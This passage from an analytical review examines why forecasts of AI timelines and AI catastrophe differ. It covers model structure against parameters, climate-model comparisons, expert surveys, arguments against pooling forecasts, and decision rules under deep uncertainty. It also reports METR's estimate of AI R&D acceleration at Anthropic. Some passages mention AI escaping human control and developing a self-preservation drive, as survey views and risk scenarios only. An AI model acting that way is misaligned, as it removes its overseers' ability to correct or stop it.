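| Less speed-up from AI before it fully automates coding | About 2 years later |
| Computation for experiments as a separate input | About 1 year later |

The first two rows are parameters and inputs, the third is a mixture, and the last is structure. In the third row, the old model left out diminishing returns to software research, an assumption the group had not noticed it was making. It also gave partly automated coding too large an effect, half from a programming bug and half from an optimistic way of filling in the values between today's AI and the superhuman coder. Structure therefore accounts for more than one but fewer than three of the five years. This is a range because the group's figures do not separate diminishing returns from the rest of the third row.

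This only partly supports the view. At least two years of the difference come from numbers, and some of the rest came from a mistake. But the group says that improving its models changed its forecasts more than new evidence did. Carlsmith's reviewers remain the clearest case of differences in numbers alone, since they used the same six premises and their estimates still differed by a factor of millions.

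### Adjustments after the model has run

Forecasters often publish a final forecast that differs from their model's output. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both in December 2025, so readers can see their adjustments.

| Forecaster | Quantity | Model output | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | Median date of an AC | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Lifland | 90th percentile for an AC | 2062 | 2085 |
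| Lifland | Chance of going from AC to superintelligence in under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Lifland | Chance of doing so in under 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| Kokotajlo | Median date of an AC | 2029 | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | Median date of a Superhuman AI Researcher | 2030 | 2031 |

Lifland moved the AC date later mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. He was encouraged by his experience with the April model, which gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder. He had forecast 2030, and by December he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

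He adjusted the model's takeoff in the other direction, towards a faster one, because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and because AI companies with abundant AI labour could move towards research that needs less computation. In January 2026, his median for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was the start of 2035, about a year and a half earlier than the model's. His median for an AC was about a year and a half later than the model's, so the interval between the two medians was about three years shorter in his forecast.

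Intuitively, Kokotajlo thought an AC could not be more than five years away, given how much AI had improved in the previous five. He mostly deferred to the model, then added a year out of caution. He was also nervous about relying heavily on METR's time-horizon trend. He widened the distribution at both ends and left a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. Some private information suggested earlier dates, but he planned to wait for more before acting on it.

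Lifland and Kokotajlo use the same equations, but Lifland added about a year and a half to the AC date and Kokotajlo added one year, so judgement moved their medians half a year further apart. Their later revisions were at least as large as these adjustments. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount. The forecasts in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) were slightly earlier still.

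However, Lifland added the extra time partly to allow for structure missing from the model, so judgement is not clearly separate from structure. A second model might have produced the same delay through its equations, and the delay would then have counted as a structural difference.

### Six climate-economy models with the same uncertainties

The main precedent for doubting that model structure causes most of the spread comes from climate economics. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2018) compares six *integrated assessment models*, which combine a model of the economy with a model of the climate. The six differ greatly in form. DICE treats the world as a single region and has 25 dynamic equations, while IGSM links an economy of 16 regions to a full-scale climate model.

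The comparison had three steps:

1. Each team ran its model with five values for each of three parameters: population growth, growth in output per person, and climate sensitivity. That made 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 runs. The values were the team's usual baseline plus or minus fixed amounts.
2. The researchers fitted a quadratic equation to each model's results. For temperature in 2100, it reproduced more than 99.5% of the variance.
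3. They drew a million values for each parameter from probability distributions common to all six models and put them through the fitted equations.

The models' median estimates of warming by 2100 ranged from 3.6 to 4.2°C, while the middle 80% of results within an average model ran from 2.8 to 5.1°C. The total standard deviation was 0.95°C, but the standard deviation of the model means was only about 0.25°C. Using the spread between models to measure uncertainty would therefore have understated it almost fourfold.

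Gillingham and colleagues report the standard deviation of the model means as a fraction of the total standard deviation. Squaring that fraction gives the share of the variance, which is the measure Draper uses.

| Result | Ratio of standard deviations | Share of variance between models |
|---|---|---|
| Economic output, 2100 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Carbon dioxide concentration, 2100 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Temperature, 2100 | 0.26 | 7% |
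| Emissions, 2100 | 0.38 | 14% |
| Climate damages, 2100 | 0.45 | 20% |
| Social cost of carbon, 2020 | 0.80 | 64% |

The exception is the *social cost of carbon*, the present value of the future damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Only three of the models calculate it, with medians of $18, $15 and $2. The lowest came from FUND, which uses a different equation for how warming causes damage. That equation has to describe a much warmer world than anyone has observed. Estimates of AI catastrophe also have to describe conditions no one has observed, so the social cost of carbon may be a better guide to them than temperature.

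Even for temperature, the 7% probably understates the importance of structure. The teams kept their own baselines, and Gillingham and colleagues suspect that modelers had revised them to agree with each other after earlier comparisons. The models also respond differently to the same parameter change. One extra degree of climate sensitivity adds about 0.4°C to warming by 2100 in the least responsive model and almost 1°C in the most responsive.

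The calculation counts that difference as parametric. Two models could both have a mean warming of 4°C, while a climate sensitivity three degrees above the baseline adds 3°C in one and 1.2°C in the other. Their projections at that sensitivity would differ by 1.8°C, but the variance between their means would be zero.

The result also depends on how uncertain the parameters are. The most influential parameter was growth in output per person, for which the researchers relied on a survey with 13 complete responses from economists. If all three parameter distributions were half as wide, the structural share for temperature would rise from 7% to roughly 22%, with no change to the models.

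Hawkins and Sutton, by contrast, found that differences between models were the largest source of uncertainty about regional temperatures by the fourth decade. The results differ partly because the two studies classify climate sensitivity differently. In the large climate models that Hawkins and Sutton used, sensitivity results from each model's equations, so disagreement about it counts as model uncertainty. Gillingham and colleagues vary sensitivity within every model, so much of the same disagreement counts as parametric uncertainty.

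### Why people disagree about AI risk

Researchers have also studied disagreement about AI risk by looking at what people believe and how they argue. These studies are about people rather than models, but they can test whether definitions or missing information explain the disagreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial project provides some support for the importance of definitions. The concerned group's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 160 times the sceptical group's. For a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including major falls in population and very low well-being, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports medians of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Two people who talk loosely about AI "going badly" could therefore seem to disagree much more than they do. But both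 groups answered the same question about existential catastrophe, and their answers to the broader question do not explain that gap.

Definitions matter even less in *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of podcast interviews. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction risk and looked for incompatible claims. They called a disagreement a *root* if it would remain after the speakers had settled the others.

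| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of all claims in the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: what leads to what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast: what will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual: what is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative: what is desirable | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitional: what a term means | About 4% | About 5.5% |

Causal claims, the closest equivalent to a model's structure, are the largest source of disagreement. Facts, definitions and values together make up only about 34% of the total. Adding forecasts raises this to 60%, but a forecast can be an input or a result. For example, AI's arrival date is an input to many models of catastrophe and the output of a timeline model.

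One of the pairs combines two types of disagreement. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks catastrophic risks are manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about a forecast (whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up) and a causal question (whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain a failure).

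The percentages describe what podcast guests said, and those guests may have other reasons for their beliefs. About three-quarters of the conclusions in the whole collection relied on at least one premise that the language models had to infer. The pattern also varies by topic. For AI's effect on jobs, forecasts were the largest root, at 48%.

Missing information could still matter if one side knew less. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views fell into two clusters: AI as a tool that humans can control, and AI as an agent that may escape control. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. A third of all respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem, which is how to get AI to pursue the goals its developers intend.

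The link between knowing about AI safety and worrying about AI may mean that learning about safety makes people more worried, or that worried people choose to learn about it. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the few safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme. Field's results are also evidence against definitions as the main cause of disagreement, since everyone received the same definition of AGI and respondents still disagreed about how AI works. 35% agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, and 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop a drive to preserve itself.

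Sharing information hardly narrowed the gap in the 2022 tournament, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), or in the adversarial project. This suggests that lack of information is not the main cause. In the adversarial project, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The two camps also seem to forecast the near future about equally well. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

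The sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial project agreed that AI would probably surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, giving this a 90% and an 88% chance respectively. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. They disagreed about how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. A model of catastrophe could represent each of these as a parameter or as a separate mechanism.

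The two groups' answers came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and doubted that long theoretical arguments were useful for forecasting. The concerned group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. This is the best evidence in these studies that judgement drives the disagreement. But giving both groups the same inputs would not end it, because people with such different assumptions would also disagree about which model to believe.

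## The view that the models should not be pooled

*Pooling* combines several probability distributions into one by a stated rule. The rule has to give each model some weight, so pooling cannot avoid the dispute over which model to believe. Some critics say that AI risk models contain too little information to deserve any weight. Others find the models informative but see no justification for one set of weights over another, so they would keep the distributions separate when choosing policies.

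### Curves that fit the same history

The most detailed criticism of an AI timeline model comes from a computational physicist, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It concerns the AI 2027 forecast of when a superhuman coder will arrive. The main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, each gave about 40% probability to a curve on which every doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes T₀, each later one is shorter by a fraction α, and the horizon starts at H₀, then after time t it is:

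H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 ÷ ln(1 − α))

The bracket falls to zero at t = T₀/α, where the horizon becomes infinite. With the forecasters' values of T₀ = 4.5 months and α = 10%, that takes 45 months. This time depends on neither the starting horizon nor the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulated arrival dates still peaked in mid-2026, though their median was 2035. Few parameters mattered more than α, yet the original model gave it a single value with no uncertainty.

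titotal then fitted two curves to METR's record, which had 11 data points at the time. One was the AI 2027 curve without its speed-up from AI's help with research, and the other accelerates more gently. Each had three adjustable parameters, and they fitted about equally well. By 2030 the AI 2027 curve gives an infinite horizon, while the gentler curve gives a horizon of a few months.

Many more curves are possible if one finds a reason to ignore the data points that don't fit. titotal drew six and endorsed none. The table shows when each curve reaches the horizons that Jurkovic (six weeks of work) and Lifland (ten years) required for a superhuman coder.

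| Curve | Six-week horizon | Ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 curve, Jurkovic's median values | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gently accelerating | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

The mid-2026 dates have passed without a superhuman coder, so new data can rule out some of these curves. But a year of data mainly rules out the curves that predicted something dramatic for that year. An average of the six would depend heavily on which curves people had thought to draw.

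titotal also ran the forecast backwards. It implied that AI research in 2025 was moving 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was 3% to 30%.

### The forecasters' reply

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and they paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They withdrew one argument for accelerating growth, that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal had shown that this makes past progress look faster than it was. They also agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent a typical run of the model, and that they should have explained that even their "exponential" case accelerates once AI helps with research. Lifland had already released a version that treats α as uncertain. He first said the critique would not move their median much, then added that it plausibly would.

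They rejected other criticisms. titotal had fitted an S-curve to scores on RE-Bench, the AI research benchmark, and found that AI was already close to the curve's ceiling of about 0.5. Lifland answered that the benchmark's reference solutions score 1.0, so the ceiling must be higher. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with the past.

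The forecasters' main defence was that a forecast of AGI cannot include every important factor without some intuitive estimates. Publishing the model at least shows where those estimates enter and lets other people change them. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response that praises the critique, gives an example. Its author had already set the probability of accelerating growth to about zero because the curve looked suspicious. By Lifland's calculation, someone who makes that change but accepts the rest of the model should still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%. The forecasters called their model the least bad one available and invited others to do better.

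A commenter who had tested the code replied that the two accelerating terms, the curve and the help from AI research, almost entirely determined the result. Another commenter thought the forecast was mostly evidence of what well-informed people intuitively expect. That is still evidence, but if modelers choose parameters that match their expectations, a pool that includes both their model and their personal forecasts counts the same judgement twice.

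titotal offered no alternative model, and some readers asked which less shoddy one they should use instead. titotal's advice was to look for plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty".

### Risk probabilities in public policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the same complaint about estimates of catastrophe. A car insurer can justify a probability by counting similar accidents. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining the physics of impacts with records of thousands of small ones. For extinction caused by AI, there are no similar past events and no reliable theory, so forecasters have only their judgement.

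Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions is little reason to trust a forecaster's estimates of very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates any smaller risk. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under logarithmic scoring, each would need to answer about a hundred million questions before the better forecaster had a 95% chance of scoring higher.

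A floor of ε affects only a fraction ε of the questions. On those, the expected loss in score is proportional to ε, so the average loss over all questions is proportional to ε². Random noise in an average of N scores shrinks as 1/√N, so N must be on the order of 1/ε⁴ for the noise to be smaller than the loss. When ε is 0.01, that is a hundred million scores.

That figure is too high, because it is based on the two forecasters answering different questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the noise would cancel and about 100,000 questions would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. But when the Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasters' accuracy with their views on long-term risk, it had only 38 questions, and nobody will ever score a forecast of extinction.

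Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned about governments using such forecasts, because governments owe people a justification for restricting what they do. They do not object to private decision-makers using them. They also distrust *expected value*, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, because an enormous loss can justify almost anything even at a small, invented probability. The mathematician Gowers (2026) gives an example of this reasoning in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* If mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. The multiplication is correct, but nobody has measured the 0.1%. If the reduction were one in a million, the expected number of lives saved would be about eight thousand.

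Distrust of the numbers doesn't by itself favour leaving AI development alone. Englander pointed out in a comment on the essay that uncertainty can be used to argue for either side. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk is also a forecast about something unprecedented. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends explicit probabilities, partly because they let people track who consistently forecasts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones that will soon be reached or missed, so the dispute is mainly about forecasts of extinction.

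The Forecasting Research Institute has since moved in the opposite direction with *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduces a dashboard on which several leading language models continually estimate the risk of disasters. According to Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the models estimate a less than 5% chance that AI will kill around a billion people by 2050. They also forecast much smaller disasters, such as those that kill a thousand people. These smaller disasters could eventually provide a track record, as small impacts do for asteroids, but extrapolating from them to large AI disasters would still require a theory that nobody has.

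### Keeping a set of distributions

Suppose we accept that two models are informative. Model A gives a 60% chance that some milestone arrives by 2035, and model B gives 20%. Weighting them equally gives 40%. A forecaster who sees no reason to give A a weight of 50% rather than 30% or 70% can keep every weight from 30% to 70%, which gives probabilities from 32% to 48%. The result is an *imprecise probability*, a set of distributions instead of a single one.

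In the discussion under the AI 2027 critique, a commenter named Anthony recommended that Lifland keep a range of medians for a parameter instead of choosing one. A modeler may find reasons for a median of 40 and for a median of 50 without knowing which reasons are stronger. Anthony would then keep 40, 50 and everything in between. Widening the distribution doesn't achieve this, because even a very wide distribution has an exact median. Some medians can still be ruled out. Anthony thought AI was improving too fast for 2060 to be a reasonable median date for AGI.

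Another commenter objected that a range is not a probability, and that forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unusual events. Anthony answered that intuition is only as reliable as the process that formed it, and people get very little feedback on forecasts of radically new events. Lifland agreed that nobody can estimate the parameters precisely, but he valued the models as frameworks for thinking about AI timelines. Anthony saw this as a reason to publish ranges, since an exact curve suggests more precision than its author claims.

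Imprecise forecasters can still learn, provided they don't start with too wide a range. Suppose the weight on model A could be anything from 10% to 90%, and new evidence is four times as likely under A as under B. Bayes' rule moves the range to between 31% and 97%. But a range of 0% to 100% would stay the same, because no finite amount of evidence moves a weight of exactly 0% or 100%.

The economist Charles Manski makes a broader case against false certainty, which he calls "incredible certitude". *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) criticises the US Congressional Budget Office for estimating in 2010, without giving a range, that health-care reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. In another of his examples, which is closer to the dispute about AI, two research groups in the 1990s published exact estimates of the cost-effectiveness of policies against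 cocaine, and their results favoured opposite policies. A committee that Manski chaired found neither study sound enough to guide policy. He argues that stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions but make them less credible, so analysts should report the whole range that credible assumptions allow.

In 2021 Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio applied this to climate models. Researchers commonly average the models in an ensemble, sometimes with subjective weights, but the three considered any choice of weights problematic and proposed a decision rule that doesn't use them.

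Narayanan and Kapoor have a different reason for keeping models apart. They think AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and they describe this view and the AI 2027 scenario as worldviews with incompatible accounts of how technology affects society. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn that mixing the two can produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". This is a good objection to a compromise model that borrows equations from each, but it doesn't apply to a weighted mixture of their forecasts, which represents uncertainty about which worldview is right. If one model forecasts a milestone around 2029 and the other around 2039, the mixture has a peak near each date and may have very little probability in 2034. The inconsistency arises only if someone reports the average date and plans for it.

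A combined number can also leave out what a planner most needs to know. Harford retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even a perfect forecast would not have shown whether people would use that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles.

### Choosing without a pooled number

A hypothetical government can either require licences for large AI training runs or spend heavily on defences against AI-enabled attacks. It has three models of AI risk. The payoffs below are made up and in arbitrary units. Each is the average result that one model predicts for one policy.

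| Policy | Low-risk model | Middle model | High-risk model | Expected value, equal weights | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 10 | 50 | −60 | 0 | −60 | 50 |
| Defences | 60 | 10 | −100 | −10 | −100 | 40 |

With equal weights, licences have the higher expected value. They also rank higher under the *worst-case rule*, which compares each policy's lowest payoff under any model. The lowest payoff for licences is −60, compared with −100 for the other policy.

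*Regret* is the difference between a policy's payoff under a model and the best payoff available under that model. If the low-risk model is right, a government that chose licences gets 10 when it could have had 60, a regret of 50. Choosing defences gives a regret of 0 in that case and 40 under each of the other models. Under *minimax regret*, the rule that Manski and his colleagues proposed for climate policy, the government chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is defences.

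The government could also work out which weights would change its decision. Licences have the higher expected value whenever the low-risk model's weight is below 4/9, or about 44%, however the rest is divided. If every weight the government considers reasonable is below that threshold, it can choose licences without settling on one. If some are above and some below, the policy with the higher expected value depends on which weight the government uses, so it needs another decision rule or another policy.

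### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed *robust decision making* as a practical method for such cases. Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It is meant for *deep uncertainty*, where the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, which model is right or how probable its inputs are. Analysts start with a proposed plan instead of a forecast:

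1. They simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, varying both the models and their inputs.
2. They search the results for the conditions that make the plan fail.
3. They revise the plan to cope with those conditions, often by adding a step that takes effect only if a warning sign appears.
4. They compare the revised plans, commonly by regret, and show decision-makers what each one gives up.

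A robust plan does reasonably well across most of these futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. A water agency in southern California used the method to test its long-term plan in 200 scenarios. The plan became very expensive when much less rain coincided with a larger than expected loss of imported water and less water seeping into the ground. The agency could prepare for that combination without agreeing on its probability.

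Sarma and colleagues, also at RAND, recommend similar planning for AGI. They compare it to defence planning, in which officials prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is. They want governments to decide in advance what evidence would make them change course, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

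Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They list "no regret" policies that should help whichever worldview is right, including early warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), by Kapoor and others, suggests that such policies exist, since it sets out near-term priorities on which the two camps largely agree.

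The harder choices involve policies that help under one model and do harm under another. Narayanan and Kapoor support wide access to powerful AI, including open models, because it prevents a few companies from holding too much power. They acknowledge that wide access could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but recommend going ahead cautiously.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues that limiting access to dangerous AI would gain at most a few months, because open models are only that far behind the leading ones. A defence that relies on a single barrier could also fail if a breakthrough made training much cheaper. The paper instead recommends protecting hospitals, power grids and other vulnerable systems, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Those measures would work against human attackers however fast AI progresses. They would do less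 if AI itself escaped control, so the case for putting them first depends on how likely that is.

### Replies to the case against pooling

Defenders of pooling reply that every choice implies weights. In the example, a government that chooses defences acts as if the low-risk model deserved a weight of at least 44%, even if it chose by regret and never discussed weights. They say it would be better to state the weight and argue about it. But the choice implies only that the weight is at least 44%, and the government can defend that with much less evidence than it would need to defend a full set of weights.

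Worst-case rules also make the choice depend entirely on the most pessimistic model. Suppose defences scored −61 under the high-risk model instead of −100. Licences would then score one unit better than defences under that model and 40 better under the middle model, but 50 worse under the low-risk model. With equal weights, defences would have the higher expected value, but the worst-case rule would still choose licences because of the one-unit difference under the high-risk model. Anyone who can add a more pessimistic model to the list can therefore control the result.

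Minimax regret avoids this problem, but adding an option that it rejects can change which of the other options it chooses. Suppose the government also considers a complete pause in AI development, with payoffs of −70, 20 and 0. All three rules reject the pause. But its payoff of 0 under the high-risk model raises the regret of defences under that model from 40 to 100, while the largest regret for licences rises only to 60. Minimax regret now chooses licences over defences, although the payoffs of both policies are unchanged.

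Critics of these methods also say that leaving out the numbers hides assumptions. Robust decision making still requires someone to decide which futures are plausible enough to simulate. A planner who writes "implausible" instead of 0.1% makes the same kind of judgement in a form that is harder to check. Narayanan, for example, said in the lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the normal-technology framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. This states the condition clearly but gives no probability for it, and a government deciding how much to spend on preparing for self-improving AI needs at least a rough estimate.

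## What happens when different models receive the same evidence

When the builders of AI risk models use the same evidence, the models' results should converge if their disagreement came from inputs, but not if it came mostly from structure. Climate researchers can test this because every group simulates the same emissions, but AI forecasters have only partial versions of the test. The most useful began in November 2026, when METR published an estimate of how fast AI was improving at Anthropic and several forecasters worked out what it implied.

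### Two versions of one model

The AI Futures Project switched its time-horizon trend from superexponential to exponential and left the rest of its model alone. This delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder (AC) by five years, but that figure overstates the effect of structure, because the exponential curve kept a doubling time chosen for a curve that bends upwards. Resetting the doubling time removed four years of the delay, leaving a difference of about one year. A fair comparison of structures fits each one to the data first.

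The group's December 2025 model produced a forecast five years later than its April 2025 model did. Structure probably mattered more in this shift, since modelling changes, including a bug fix, accounted for about three of the five years.

Statistical assumptions can matter as much as a model's equations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of them can change estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten. Much of the measured progress may come from better training data, or from a few algorithms that help more in larger training runs. A model that multiplies software by hardware treats the two as separate. If many software gains appear only at larger scale, that structure is wrong, and software would improve more slowly on fixed hardware than the model predicts.

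### Whether research labour can replace computation

Takeoff models depend heavily on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If research labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to computation, a company that wants the most progress for its money will raise its ratio of labour to computation by σ%. In the CES function, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), so the AI Futures Model's default ρ of −0.155 gives a σ of 0.87. When σ is below 1, a shortage of either input eventually limits progress, however much of the other there is.

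When σ is exactly 1, the CES function becomes a simple product of powers, called a *Cobb-Douglas* function. Ryan Greenblatt proposed one for AI companies in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

rate of software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here means *serial* speed. A value of 4 means labour is as useful as if every employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Research compute is the computation available for experiments. Greenblatt suggests using the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

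The table uses the same weights with three values of σ. It shows how many times faster software would improve if labour grew and research compute did not.

| σ | Labour × 4 | Labour × 20 | Labour × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 45 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 8.5 | 318 |

With four times the labour, the highest prediction is only about 40% above the lowest, but with a thousand times the labour, it is more than a hundred times the lowest. It will therefore be hard to use measurements from today's companies to distinguish between model structures whose predictions differ enormously after full automation.

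How much σ matters also depends on what researchers measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated the implied uplift in researchers' total output, assuming that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. Cobb-Douglas gives an uplift of √8, or 2.83. CES functions with a wide range of elasticities give 2.75 to 2.91. A model in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code gives 2.33 to 2.66.

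These answers are close because the amount of code depends partly on how researchers spend their time. If σ is 0.5, faster coding leaves other work as the bottleneck, so researchers move away from coding. Producing eight times as much code then requires AI to make each hour of coding 23 times as productive. If σ is 2, researchers spend 83% of their time coding, and a 4.8-fold speed-up is enough. The differences in coding speed and in time spent coding nearly cancel. They cancel most closely when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, so the answers are this close partly because Kwa's figure happened to be eight.

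If Anthropic had instead reported that each hour of coding produced eight times as much, the same equations would give an uplift of 2.2 with σ at 0.5 and 4.5 with σ at 2. The forecasts would be much further apart even though the structural disagreement would be identical.

The input is also open to dispute because AI may write more lines than a person would for the same function. If it writes 1.83 times as many, Kwa's version with two kinds of code gives an uplift of only 1.84 to 2.08. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

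### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at Anthropic's overall progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. The staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

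METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public measurement is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

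Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis, and changing the analysis widens the range, so even this input contains some structural uncertainty. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

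The shape of the trend is also uncertain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the public models alone could be consistent with a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model and no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the commenter dprkay (2026) fitted the scores quite well with a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. A jump raises the current level of AI but is weaker evidence of how fast it will improve next year.

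METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw early signs that this might change.

METR's staff agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything that was not public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers.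 The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR disclosed the removals and added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

Forecasters outside Anthropic therefore shared METR's conclusions but not its evidence. Each of them had to decide how much to trust the 80%.

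### From a doubled pace to a date

The AI Futures Project responded within a week with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which estimated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 in the AECI estimate to a baseline of 1 gives about the same number. The update then used several methods to forecast the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI system that can fully automate AI research.

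| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Linear extension of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, assuming a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
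| Exponential extension of self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The dates span about a year and a half. That range is not purely structural, because some methods also use other data, such as staff surveys or Anthropic's figures on automation. The closest comparison is between the filtered model and the linear extension of research taste, which the group describes as a simplified version of the filtered model. Their dates differ by five to seven months. The filtered model usually starts with better research taste and includes further speed-ups as AI automates more of the research.

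The group filtered the model by keeping its equations and parameter distributions and discarding simulations that did not match the observed speed-up. Even Kokotajlo's August settings had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November, so the filter kept an unusual minority of simulations. In a typical remaining simulation, AI's research taste already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecasts moved later, because the simulations that met both requirements improved more slowly than those selected on the November figure alone.

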